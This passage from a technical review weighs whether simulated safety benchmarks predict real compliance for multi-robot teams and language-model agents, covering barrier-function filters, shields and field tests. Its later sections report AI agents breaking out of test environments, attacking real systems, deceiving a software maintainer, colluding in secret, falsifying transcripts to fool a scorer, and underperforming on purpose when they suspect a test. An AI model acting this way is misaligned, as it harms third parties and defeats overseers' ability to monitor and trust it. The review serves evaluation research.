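| Domain randomisation | 10 | 20 |
| Safe-RMM, an earlier method trained without delay | 15 | 6 |
| RSR-MARL, the new method without its filter | 42 | 12 |

The best method in simulation was also the best on hardware, but simulation poorly predicted the ranking of the other three. Researchers often use domain randomisation, which adds random noise to observations during training, to help policies transfer to real robots. Of those three methods, it had the fewest collisions in simulation and the most on hardware.

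These results are rare direct evidence on whether safety benchmarks predict constraint compliance in deployment, but they are weak. Smith and colleagues do not state how many hardware trials each count covers, so nobody can calculate a collision rate or a margin of error. The simulated highway also differs from the miniature tracks. For each number of obstacles, every method had the same collision count on the oval as on the highway, which would be surprising if the trials were independent. Repeating the experiment and publishing the number of trials would be very useful, and the cars and software already exist.

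### Which causes have been measured

The papers suggest many reasons why real teams behave differently from simulated ones, but few papers change one factor at a time and measure the effect on real robots.

The simulated gripper for the two arms lacked a part, but nobody measured the effect of leaving it out. More accurate shapes do not always help. Labiosa and Hanna (2025), in *Multi-Robot Collaboration through Reinforcement Learning and Abstract Simulation*, trained pairs of humanoid robots to play soccer in a very simple simulator, then ran ten real trials in each of six set-ups. Policies trained with simulated robots about four times their real size succeeded in 83 percent of trials, compared with 52 percent for policies trained with realistic sizes. The researchers suggest that larger robots touch the ball more easily, which makes teamwork easier to learn. However, these trials measured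 goals, and a constraint on distance between robots might well need accurate sizes.

**Control frequency** is how often the policy chooses a new action. Luo and colleagues trained at 4 actions per second, but their real arms needed 20 commands per second. They interpolated the missing commands to prevent jerks and oscillation, but did not report what happened without interpolation.

In *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory*, Abdalwhab, Beltrame and St-Onge (2026) trained a policy at 20 updates per second for two mobile robots that collect parts from machines. They then tested it in simulation at rates from 10 to 120 updates per second, with ten runs per rate in each of two layouts. The robots never collided in the easier layout. In the harder one, they sometimes collided at low rates but never at rates above 20. The smallest distance between the robots did not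 differ significantly between rates, so the effect of update rate on safety is uncertain.

The update rate affected performance differently on the real robots than in simulation. The hardware tests covered 20 to 120 updates per second and did not include 10. In the first layout, the robots ran only once at each rate, for one minute. An operator therefore can't assume that the best rate in simulation is also the best on real robots.

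Smith and colleagues measured a network delay of 10 to 20 milliseconds over Wi-Fi, and cite 50 to 200 milliseconds for vehicle networks in ordinary use. The cars sent messages only five times a second, so a car's information could be about 0.2 seconds old even with a fast network. At 1 metre per second, a neighbouring car would move 20 centimetres in that time. The full method, trained with delays and run with its safety filter, had no hardware collisions, while Safe-RMM, trained without delays, had six. This is the best hardware evidence here that delay matters, although Safe-RMM may differ in other ways. Training with delays was not enough on its own, since the same method had 12 collisions without its filter.

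Abdalwhab and colleagues attribute their simulated collisions partly to sensor noise, which the policy had not encountered in training. In the tests, they added typical errors of 10 centimetres to the robots' positions and 1 centimetre to the laser measurements, based on published accuracy figures. They added this noise at every update rate, so the experiment does not separate the effect of noise from the effect of update rate. Training with noise does not reliably solve the problem. When Labiosa and Hanna added noise to their soccer robots' observations during training, average success in a more realistic simulator fell from 88 to 52 percent.

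**Lost messages.** None of these studies reports a hardware test in which messages occasionally fail to arrive. The closest test switched communication off entirely, and the cars had four collisions across the two tracks, compared with none when they could communicate. Occasional message loss is more likely in a warehouse, and it could be harder to handle because a robot may not know that its information is out of date.

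The hardware evidence is strongest for contact, though it concerns task success rather than constraint compliance. In the real soccer trials, leaving out random variation in the ball's motion after it touches a robot reduced success from 83 to 28 percent. *CLASH* (2026) studied collisions between two blocks, one held by a single robot arm. A model adjusted with real data predicted the outcome more accurately than MuJoCo, which several safe MARL benchmarks use. Neither study measured collisions between robots. Labiosa and Hanna's training simulator did not model such collisions, so its robots could not learn from them.

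A drone pushes air downwards, which can disturb another drone flying below it. Zhang and colleagues state that their framework does not account for disturbances to the drones' motion, and leave this to future work. Their seven drones stayed safe in a crowded corridor, but the trials did not measure the effect of airflow separately.

The Robotarium's real robots cannot run the software that the simulator uses for its barrier certificate, which acts as the safety filter, so they solve the same equations with a different program. Jain and colleagues found that the two programs sometimes produce different commands in the same situation, so the safety filter itself differed between simulation and hardware. They did not measure how much this contributed to the gap.

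## Safety filters that overrule the learned policy

In several of the hardware trials, a safety filter could overrule the learned policy. A good enough filter can prevent every collision even if the policy keeps proposing dangerous moves. To judge the training method from a collision-free record, readers therefore need to know how the filter works, when it can fail and how often it intervened.

### A control barrier function for two robots

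Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity that is positive while the robots are safe and zero at the boundary of safety. Suppose two robots at positions p₁ and p₂ must stay at least d apart. A simple barrier function is the squared distance between them minus the squared safe distance:

h = |p₁ − p₂|² − d²

The filter limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The designer chooses α, a positive number. When the robots are far apart, h is large and they may approach each other quickly. As h shrinks, the maximum rate at which it may fall also shrinks. If the condition always holds, h at time t is at least h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero, so robots that start a safe distance apart stay a safe distance apart.

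At each step, the policies propose velocities u₁ and u₂, and the filter finds the closest velocities v₁ and v₂ that meet the condition:

minimise |v₁ − u₁|² + |v₂ − u₂|²

subject to 2(p₁ − p₂)·(v₁ − v₂) ≥ −αh

The left side of the constraint is dh/dt written out. The optimisation problem is a small quadratic program, a standard type that a computer can solve many times a second.

Suppose two robots drive straight at each other in an aisle. They are 2 metres apart, d is 1 metre and α is 1 per second, so h is 4 − 1 = 3. Each policy outputs a speed of 1 metre per second, which closes the gap at 2 metres per second. Then dh/dt is 2 × 2 × (−2) = −8, below the limit of −3. The highest closing speed that meets the condition is 3/(2 × 2) = 0.75 metres per second, and the smallest change that achieves it slows each robot to 0.375 metres per second. With α at 4, the limit would be −12 and the filter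 would not change either speed.

As the robots get closer, the permitted closing speed falls towards zero, and they end up facing each other about a metre apart. The filter changes only the part of their motion that brings them together, so a robot steers around the other only if its policy outputs that manoeuvre. A benchmark would record no collisions, but also no completed deliveries.

### What the guarantee assumes

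The proof that h stays positive holds only under certain conditions.

- The model of the robots' motion must be correct. The example assumes that a robot moves at exactly the commanded velocity, which is false if its wheels slip.
- Position data must be recent. If the data are half a second old and the robots are closing at 2 metres per second, robots that appear to be 2 metres apart are really 1 metre apart, already at the limit. Smith and colleagues widened the safety margins on their miniature cars to allow for delayed messages.
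- The motors and brakes must be strong enough. Suppose the robots are 1.5 metres apart, still closing at 2 metres per second, and each can brake at 1 metre per second squared. The filter would order a closing speed of about 0.4 metres per second, but the robots need 1 metre to stop and have only half a metre to spare.
- A safe joint action must exist. Robots that can stop instantly always have one, because they can all stop. Vehicles with limited brakes, or aircraft that must keep moving to stay up, may not.

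Better barrier functions account for the limits of the motors. In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) compute how close two vehicles would come if both did their best to avoid each other, for every combination of relative position, heading and speed. The barrier function is that minimum distance minus the safe distance, so it turns negative as soon as a violation becomes unavoidable, which may be well before the violation happens. For a pair of simulated air taxis, the computation took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

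Yun and colleagues use a filter for single robots that simulates a backup manoeuvre from the current state. It allows only actions after which the manoeuvre can still reach a small region already proved safe. The robot then always has a feasible action within its motor limits, provided the model of its motion is correct.

Choi and colleagues also tested a filter based on an exponential control barrier function, a common design that does not account for limits on acceleration. With four simulated quadrotors, neither filter allowed a violation. With eight quadrotors flying between two lines, vehicles were too close together in 8.8 percent of the recorded data with the exponential filter and in none of it with the new filter. Crowding also creates conflicts between pairs, so the acceleration limits may not explain the whole difference.

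### Shields and contracts

A shield does a similar job by checking actions against a formal model. Engineers write the safety rules in logic and build a finite model of everything that can happen. A program starts with all the states that break no rule, removes any state where every action might lead outside the set, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. While the system runs, the shield blocks any action that could lead outside the remaining states.

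Filtering unsafe actions is straightforward if one central shield can check the team's joint action, but harder if each robot needs its own list of allowed actions. For example, two robots at a warehouse crossing collide only if both go. If each robot has to be safe whatever the other does, both can only wait, so neither ever crosses.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) solves this with contracts, in which each agent guarantees something to the others. If robot 7 guarantees that it will wait, robot 3 may go. This reasoning can become circular, with each robot safe only because the others keep their guarantees. The method therefore checks all the guarantees together and gives each agent a list of allowed actions. Whichever actions the agents choose from their lists, every guarantee is met.

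In one of the six simulated environments, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third passes through. The safety rule requires that the third agent always have a route back until it reaches the goal. A door-holder might leave, so without contracts the third agent's shield has to keep it out of the doorways. If both holders guarantee by contract to stay, the third agent can go through. In the largest environments, the program tried up to 12,001 sets of guarantees and certified up to 390 of them. A learning algorithm then chose among the certified sets based on the reward the team earned.

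Adalat and colleagues plot reward rather than violations in their main comparison because the certified shields rule out violations in the model. The proof does not extend to transitions that the model leaves out, or to another supplier's robot whose behavior is not guaranteed. It also covers only the written rule, which in their warehouse environment is that an unloaded robot must not keep blocking a robot that is queuing with a requested shelf. Following that rule does not show that real robots would avoid contact.

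### When pairwise guarantees clash

A filter that works for every pair of robots can still fail for three. Choi and colleagues show this with three simulated air taxis. The first flies at 110 knots towards two others, each about 1.4 kilometres away. Any two of the aircraft could avoid a violation if the third were absent. But the turn that keeps the first aircraft away from one of the others conflicts with what it must do to avoid the other, and the aircraft come closer than the safe limit even though all three try to avoid each other. Control engineers call such a state a leaky corner, and finding all of them would require analysing every possible group of aircraft together.

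The proposed remedy has three layers. The learned policy is trained to keep each aircraft from having more than one other aircraft nearby at a time. If several come close anyway, a second component selects the neighbour that poses the most urgent danger. The filter then corrects the action for that pair. During training, the filter stays off for the first half of the steps so that the agents can explore, and the safe distance then gradually increases. Training also penalises an agent when it has more than one neighbour within a set range and they are still approaching.

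Choi and colleagues tested this in 25 simulated episodes per method, with eight air taxis merging into one corridor and sixteen on two crossing corridors. The table gives average travel time in seconds and the percentage of recorded data in which two aircraft were closer than the required 1,500 feet.

| How the policy was trained | Merging, time | Merging, too close | Crossing, time | Crossing, too close |
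|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 675.6 | 0.055 | 987.4 | 0.058 |
| Filter, no penalty | 617.9 | 0.042 | 780.5 | 0.129 |
| Filter and penalty | 450.5 | 0.021 | 660.8 | 0.056 |

None of the methods eliminated violations, and the guarantee formally covers only pairs of aircraft. The full method cut travel time by a third in both scenarios, but its safety advantage over the policy trained without a filter nearly disappeared at the crossing. Unlike these aircraft, which cannot stop in the air, warehouse robots can stop, so a conflict between them is more likely to cause gridlock than a collision.

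### What zero collisions says about the policy

With quadrotors, which can hover, the filter did keep the vehicles apart. Choi and colleagues compared nine training methods in simulation, and none led to a violation unless the vehicles started too close together. A benchmark that scored only collisions would rank all nine equally, even though the average number of waypoints reached ranged from 1.74 to 2.42 in a test with six quadrotors and three waypoints each. The Robotarium has its own, different filter, so the zero collisions there were also uninformative about the learned policies.

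A better policy can still make a large practical difference. Choi and colleagues flew three real drones through two shared waypoints. With the full method, the drones finished in 12.95 seconds. With a policy trained without the filter, they took 25.29 seconds, because the filter held one drone back from the others and it missed a waypoint and had to go round again. These appear to be single flights, but they show that when a filter secures compliance, a benchmark gain may predict fewer interventions and better throughput.

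In *SAGE*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often the policy needed the filter. In nine simulated scenarios, three agents carried a shared load through gates and corridors. The baseline was HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO in which the agents update one after another. The researchers added a barrier-function filter, then two changes to training. "Unsafe proposals" is the percentage of the policy's actions that broke at least one of the filter's constraints before correction.

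| Method | Success (%) | Collision steps per 1,000 | Load dropped (%) | Unsafe proposals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAPPO, no filter | 67.3 | 127.5 | 16.0 | Not reported |
| HAPPO with filter | 59.3 | 1.9 | 37.4 | 24.2 |
| With filter and TALO | 66.9 | 1.4 | 27.7 | 19.3 |
| With filter and SAIL | 67.7 | 1.4 | 25.6 | 12.4 |
| SAGE (filter, TALO and SAIL) | 71.0 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 14.2 |

The filter accounts for nearly all of the fall in collisions. The few that remain may occur because it relies on an approximate one-step prediction of how the agents and load will move. However, the share of episodes in which the agents dropped the load more than doubled, perhaps because the filter's sudden corrections disturbed their coordination. An operator who also needs to avoid dropping loads on people might be worse off with the filter, even though the benchmark's collision cost fell by 98.5 percent.

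The methods also rank differently by collisions than by unsafe proposals. SAGE had the fewest collisions, but the version with SAIL alone made fewer unsafe proposals. The results varied a lot between evaluation runs, so neither ranking is certain.

How often the policy proposes unsafe actions matters because filters sometimes fail. Suppose a robot chooses 10 actions a second and late sensor data disable its filter on one step in 10,000. About 3.6 actions an hour then reach the motors unchecked. If 24 percent of proposals are unsafe, nearly one unsafe action an hour gets through. If only 0.1 percent are unsafe, one gets through about every 280 hours. Many of these actions would not cause a collision, because the filter is set to intervene well before contact. But the calculation assumes that filter failures and unsafe proposals are unrelated, and both may be more common in crowded areas.

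A low proposal rate can still be misleading if researchers measured it with the filter on, because the filter keeps robots out of difficult situations that the policy would otherwise get into. Testing the same policy in simulation with the filter off would show whether the rate stays low.

### Whether to train with the filter

Filters may make benchmark cost largely irrelevant, but only for the harms in their constraints and only while their assumptions hold. If collisions stay near zero whichever policy is installed, the operator should arguably choose the policy with the best throughput and spend the safety budget on the filter's sensors, brakes and motion model. The results for the nine quadrotor methods support this argument, while the air taxis and the dropped loads show its limits.

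Others argue that training with the filter makes the policy itself more dependable. In the quadrotor tests, policies trained with the filter reached more waypoints and had fewer potential conflicts than those trained without it. Yun and colleagues trained single simulated robots through their filter and report complete safety with higher reward than every baseline.

But a filter can also remove the incentive to learn. If a robot proposes 1 metre per second or 2 and the filter reduces both to 0.375, the outcome is the same, so the learning algorithm has no reason to prefer the safer proposal. This may be why HAPPO trained with a plain filter still made unsafe proposals 24 percent of the time. SAIL addresses the problem by replacing the filter, in the training calculation only, with a soft penalty under which different proposals still give different results. The agents continue to execute the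 strictly filtered action. (TALO has a separate purpose, which is to bring each agent's policy update closer to what would help the whole team.)

SAIL halved the rate of unsafe proposals in the main comparison, but under deployment settings the rate fell only from 29 to 21 percent. The air taxi results also suggest that adding the filter is not enough, since at the crossing the policy trained with the filter but without the penalty had more than twice as many violations as the policy trained with neither. Training with a filter therefore seems most useful when it also discourages actions that trigger the filter, which Smith and colleagues do by subtracting reward whenever the filter intervenes.

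Li and colleagues do not report collisions for their SAIL or SAGE policies with the filter switched off, which would be the most direct test of whether the policies had become safer. They also ran SAGE on two real humanoid robots that carried boards and tables with a human partner. The filter treated the person's movement as given and adjusted only the robots' movements. In the two formations with reported measurements, the smallest clearance from an obstacle was about 9 centimetres. These trials show that the system can work, but they included no comparison with an unfiltered policy.

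### Two field tests on Interstate 24

The largest road tests of these methods took place on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. In November 2022, researchers put 100 partly automated cars into ordinary traffic to smooth out stop-and-go waves. The cars used various control algorithms, not all of them learned, according to *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023). *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the learned controllers, which used single-agent reinforcement learning despite the size of the fleet. The cars did not communicate with each other, but a central server sent them information about traffic ahead. The controllers managed speed but not steering.

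One type of controller worked through adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the car in front, so the cruise control probably prevented rear-end collisions in those cars. The other type commanded acceleration directly, so safe following depended on the policy and on any safeguards between it and the engine and brakes. The same crash-free record would therefore be much weaker evidence about the policy in cars with the first type.

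The simulations for the test also provide little evidence about safe following. Jang and colleagues compared candidate controllers on fuel economy, throughput and speed, and the simulated human drivers had built-in collision avoidance.

The second test did use multi-agent learning, but its agents were road signs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, trained eight simulated signs with MAPPO and then deployed the policy on 67 real ones in March 2024. Several layers enforce the highway authority's rules:

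- A mask removes any speed limit more than 10 miles per hour above the one on the next sign down the road.
- A guard keeps the posted limit close to the actual speed of traffic.
- Another guard applies the legal maximum for that stretch of road.
- A final guard prevents a single sign from showing a higher limit than the signs on both sides of it.

Zhang and colleagues report how often the guards intervened over 8.9 million decisions, which few of the robot studies do. On the 57 signs with the usual maximum of 70 miles per hour, the guards left the policy's choice unchanged 98.4 percent of the time westbound and 97.5 percent eastbound. These rates fell to 93.1 and 86.6 percent in the busiest hours, when variable limits matter most. Including the other ten signs, which have a lower legal maximum, reduced the all-day rates to 81.3 and 87.3 percent, mainly because the policy kept choosing limits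 above that maximum.

These figures count the policy's choices after the mask removed forbidden options, so they do not show how often the network alone would have broken the 10-mile rule. They also measure compliance with rules about what signs may display, and the paper leaves the effect on road safety to later analysis.

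## Teams of language-model agents and the effect of being tested

The guards on the highway signs enforce rules that a program can check, such as a maximum number on a display, but teams of language-model agents usually get their rules as sentences. A language-model agent is a text-generating neural network connected to software that runs the commands it writes and returns the results as text. This repeats, sometimes thousands of times, until the agent finishes its task or runs out of budget.

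In a warehouse, a safety filter might keep two robots a metre apart. A language-model agent that schedules the robots might instead be told "do not disturb the staff", and it has to work out whether a particular order would disturb them. The agents also coordinate by writing to one another, so one can persuade another to break a rule or to follow it. An agent may also be able to tell from what it reads that its task is a test. A robot's policy can also behave differently in a simulator, but it does not reason about whether it is being tested.

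### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a language model's recognition, or suspicion, that it is being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes models that deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities or present themselves as safer than they are. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of both deception and evaluation awareness could look harmless in tests and act differently once deployed.

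A test score predicts conduct in deployment only if the test runs are a fair sample of that conduct, which is a matter of external validity. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share s of test runs and a share s′ of deployment runs. Its violation rate is v₁ when it suspects a test and v₀ when it does not. Then:

test rate = s·v₁ + (1 − s)·v₀

deployment rate = s′·v₁ + (1 − s′)·v₀

test rate − deployment rate = (s − s′)(v₁ − v₀)

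Suppose the model suspects a test in 90 percent of test runs (s) and 10 percent of deployment runs (s′). If it breaks rules in 1 percent of runs when suspicious and 20 percent otherwise, the overall rate of rule-breaking is 2.9 percent in testing and 18.1 percent in deployment. If the model is careless when it thinks nothing is real, the 1 and 20 percent rates might be reversed, giving 18.1 percent in testing and 2.9 percent in deployment. More test runs would not reduce the error in either case.

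Experimental evidence supports the first direction. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. Measured awareness rose from 1 or 2 percent in an early-2025 Claude model to 20.6 percent in experimental models.

Hiding a test is also difficult. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, put an agent in a closed computing environment and tried to conceal whose it was. According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, the agent still identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was.

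### Single models that took the real internet for a simulation

In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Each run involved only one model. The prompts stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it.

Anthropic found three of the incidents, covering six runs, by searching about 141,000 transcripts. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would have about a 4 percent chance of including at least one such run, although the rate was probably much higher under the conditions that led to the incidents. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed a risk of misconduct this severe. None of them included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real.

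The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which kept writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly judged the evidence to be real about 1 percent of the time.

Anthropic then replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, with added evidence that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the system might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 percent. If the model had acted this way because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have reduced the behaviour. After an unambiguous statement that the machine was on the public internet, no replay continued along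 the original route, though in 22 percent the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Written rules also became less effective within a few turns. A reminder to stay within the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays when it came last in the text, but in only 40 percent when three of the model's own turns followed it. A barrier function, by contrast, applies the same condition at every step.

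Claude Opus 4.7 failed for a different reason. It identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise, and the prompt had not defined which systems were allowed. In replays, it engaged with the company's system 69 percent of the time. Extra evidence that the company was real barely changed this rate, but a notice forbidding access cut it to 23 percent, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. The missing rule affected this model's behaviour more than any belief about being in a test.

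### Replays with a real person as the target

UK AISI had its own incident in July 2026, during tests whose conditions its *Incident Report* describes as "deliberately permissive". The agents had internet access and ran without some of their usual safeguards. Simon Willison quotes the institute's count of 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that these actions occurred in 10 of the attempts, which gives a violation rate of about 8 percent.

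Mythos 5 accounted for most of them. It took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (95 percent interval about 11 to 35 percent), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, the model tried to deceive a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The model described the website involved as "genuinely real", as quoted in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, but apparently treated the people there as part of the test.

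UK AISI replayed the scenario in simulation, and its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. The model may not have believed this, but Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

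This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that an unambiguous statement stopped the original plan. Both results may be right, because the two experiments used different scenarios and different statements, one about a machine and one about a person. Neither supports the assumption that a model that misbehaves in a simulation would behave well if it knew the truth. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misbehavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

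Newer Claude models attacked less often in UK AISI's replay, but they more often said they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. In Anthropic's September simulations, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were less likely than Mythos 5 to conclude that the scenario was fake, and less likely to do severe harm when they reached that conclusion. These results favour the training explanation, at least in Anthropic's scenarios.

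### A team that was not supposed to be one

The largest incident of 2026 began in July, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark, each meant to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for the evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

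Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, a problem that the benchmark's developers estimate affects 30 to 40 percent of its target programs. The agents worked together to find ways to cheat the scoring program, and most of those that joined the attack were trying to learn how the scoring worked. They had identified the setting as an evaluation, and trying to pass it made their conduct worse.

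The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for continuing. Of 533 agents that had been in the group for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 480 joined, or over 90 percent. If tests of individual agents had found that 1 percent would attack an outside company, and the agents had decided independently, about five of the 533 would have joined. Statistically, the incident counts as one event because the 700 decisions influenced one another.

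Agents occasionally enforced a rule by messaging each other. One agent asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another refused on ethical grounds, and the first agent appears to have complied. But no agent alerted a human, and a search of about 1,300 transcripts found at most six in which an agent considered doing so.

At least 96 transcripts also contained entries that the agents had deliberately falsified. Those that the investigators found were small, obvious trials, intended to help fool the automatic scorer. A benchmark that scores a team from its own records would still need to check that the agents cannot alter them. (Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and expect that some errors remain, so their counts are approximate.)

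### What simulated tests of rule-keeping scored

After its own incidents, Anthropic built simulated tests and ran them on eight of its released models. One was a hacking exercise that models could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Its score is the share of runs with at least one severely harmful action. Another, the sandbox test, gave models ordinary programming work that they could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of their closed environment.

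The third test is the closest to a team benchmark. It recreated parts of the attack on Hugging Face, including a message board where other agents had supposedly left notes on how to carry out the attack. All figures are percentages of runs.

| Claude model | Severe harm in hacking exercise | Tried to cross sandbox boundary | Joined simulated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 | 0 |
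| Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 | 0 |
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 15 | 0 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 | 0 |

The Spearman correlation between the models' rankings on the first two tests is exactly zero. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox but did severe harm in a third of the hacking runs. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to attempt an escape, but its own figures show a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6. With only eight models, the correlation is very uncertain, but an operator could not choose a model by its result on one test and expect it to do well on the other.

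The zeros in the third column are encouraging but limited evidence. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring joined the attack in 38 percent of runs, so the test can detect the behaviour. The error bar on that figure is consistent with about 50 runs. If each released model also had about 50 runs, zero attacks would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent. The test also apparently had only one live agent at a time, with notes on a board instead of live exchanges, so no other agent could answer its doubts or press it to keep a promise, as agents did in July. The test covered Claude models, whereas the July agents were OpenAI models.

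None of these scores has been compared with the models' behavior in ordinary use. Anthropic does not know how often impossible tasks or unclear permissions arise in such use, and its automated tester tries to provoke misconduct, which probably raises the measured rates. The incidents allow only a crude comparison. Opus 4.7 had one of the lower scores in the hacking exercise but accounted for four of the seven runs that attacked real systems. That may only reflect how many of each model's runs were accidentally connected to the internet.

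### How suspicion weakens a test score

In the simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 never did severe harm in a run where its reasoning described both the systems and the people as real. By the formula above, the test might therefore greatly overstate the danger in deployment, where everything is real, but only if the model recognises a real situation as real. Mythos 5 failed to do so in the run that Anthropic assessed in September.

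Newer models do better but still sometimes fail to acknowledge that real systems are real. Anthropic showed Mythos 5.1 the transcripts of two incidents involving real systems and asked whether the systems were real. It answered correctly about 65 percent of the time for one incident and 79 percent for the other, while Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did so at most 22 percent of the time. The transcripts showed another model's actions, and Mythos 5.1 might judge its own situation differently.

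A clean test record is also weaker evidence if the agents suspected they were being tested. Suppose a team of agents completes 300 test runs without a violation. The usual upper bound on its violation rate is 1 percent. If the agents suspected a test in 270 of those runs, only the other 30 show how they behave when they don't suspect one, and the upper bound on their violation rate in that case is about 9.5 percent. This calculation assumes that the tester can identify those 30 runs. Apollo Research notes that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, and argues that outside evaluators therefore need access to the model's internal workings.

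## What evidence would make a claim of compliance credible

A checkable claim of compliance includes the system version, the constraint, the operating conditions, the exposure (the number of hours, miles or episodes observed), the violation rate, and the confidence in that rate. Without the version, conditions and exposure, a clean test record means little. A claim that omits any of the six is hard to refute. For example, if a supplier promises only a "safe" fleet and a robot hits a rack, the supplier can reply that the promise didn't cover wet floors or old software.

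Benchmark papers often conclude that a method is safe, or safer than earlier ones. The table shows such a conclusion rewritten for SafeDiSTL, using Zheng and colleagues' results for pushing a package past one obstacle. The last column gives an invented example of the kind of claim a warehouse operator needs.

| Part of the claim | Benchmark | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Six teams of policies, each from its own SafeDiSTL training run | Policies 3.2 and safety filter 1.4 on twenty robots |
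| Constraint | The team avoids the obstacle throughout the episode | No robot touches a person, a rack or another robot |
| Conditions | Three simulated robots, one obstacle, 500 fixed starting conditions | One named building, dry floor, at most 300 orders an hour, trained staff |
| Exposure | 3,000 episodes | 3,000 fleet-hours over 18 weeks |
| Violation rate | 18 percent of episodes | None observed, so at most 0.1 percent of hours |
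| Confidence | 95 percent interval of 12 to 24 percent for the average over training runs | 95 percent, if the hours are independent |

In this form, the benchmark result is clearly about simulated robots, which broke the constraint in nearly one in five episodes. The result is still useful because MAPPO broke the constraint in nine out of ten. The warehouse claim no longer applies if the operator retrains the policies, changes the filter or moves the fleet to another building.

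*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this form for a single self-driving car. The researchers tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated town. The stated conditions are city streets with a 30-mile-an-hour limit, in daytime and in sunny or cloudy weather. The estimated crash rate is about 3 per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times that of average human drivers. The car also stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts during the tests. The developers then fixed that fault, so the estimate describes the software before the repair.

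Anyone claiming compliance should also state who or what counts the violations. The survey by Li and colleagues of agents that write robot programs reports that the best of thirteen automatic detectors had a balanced accuracy of only 0.77 when judging whether a robot arm had succeeded. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a detector labels correctly. Suppose a fleet has a contact in 1 percent of hours, and a detector correctly labels 77 percent of the hours with a contact and 77 percent of the hours without one. It would report contacts in about 24 percent of hours, nearly all of them false, and miss almost a quarter of the real ones.

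### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Three thousand fleet-hours are expensive and simulated hours are cheap. Paired trials let a tester use both:

estimate = average of f over all simulated runs + average of (Y − f) over the pairs

Here f is 1 if a simulated run contains a violation and 0 if it does not, and Y is defined the same way for the matching real run. The second term measures the simulator's average error and corrects for it.

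Suppose 10,000 simulated runs have a violation rate of 2 percent. In 100 further trials, each pairing a real run with a simulated one, 4 real runs and 2 simulated runs contain a violation. The correction is (4 − 2)/100, or 2 percentage points, and adding it to the simulated rate gives an estimate of 4 percent. The real trials alone would also give 4 percent, because the simulator had the same violation rate in the pairs as in the large sample. If the rate in the 10,000 runs had been 3 percent, the estimate would have been 5 percent.

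What the simulated runs can add is precision. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary if the tester repeated everything, is

√[ variance of f / 10,000 + variance of (Y − f) / 100 ]

The first term alone contributes only about 0.14 percentage points. The second term depends on whether the simulated and real violations happen in the same pairs.

| Simulated violations that coincide with a real one | Pairs that disagree | Standard error (percentage points) |
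|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 1.4 |
| One | 4 | 2.0 |
| Neither | 6 | 2.4 |
| Real trials alone | – | 2.0 |

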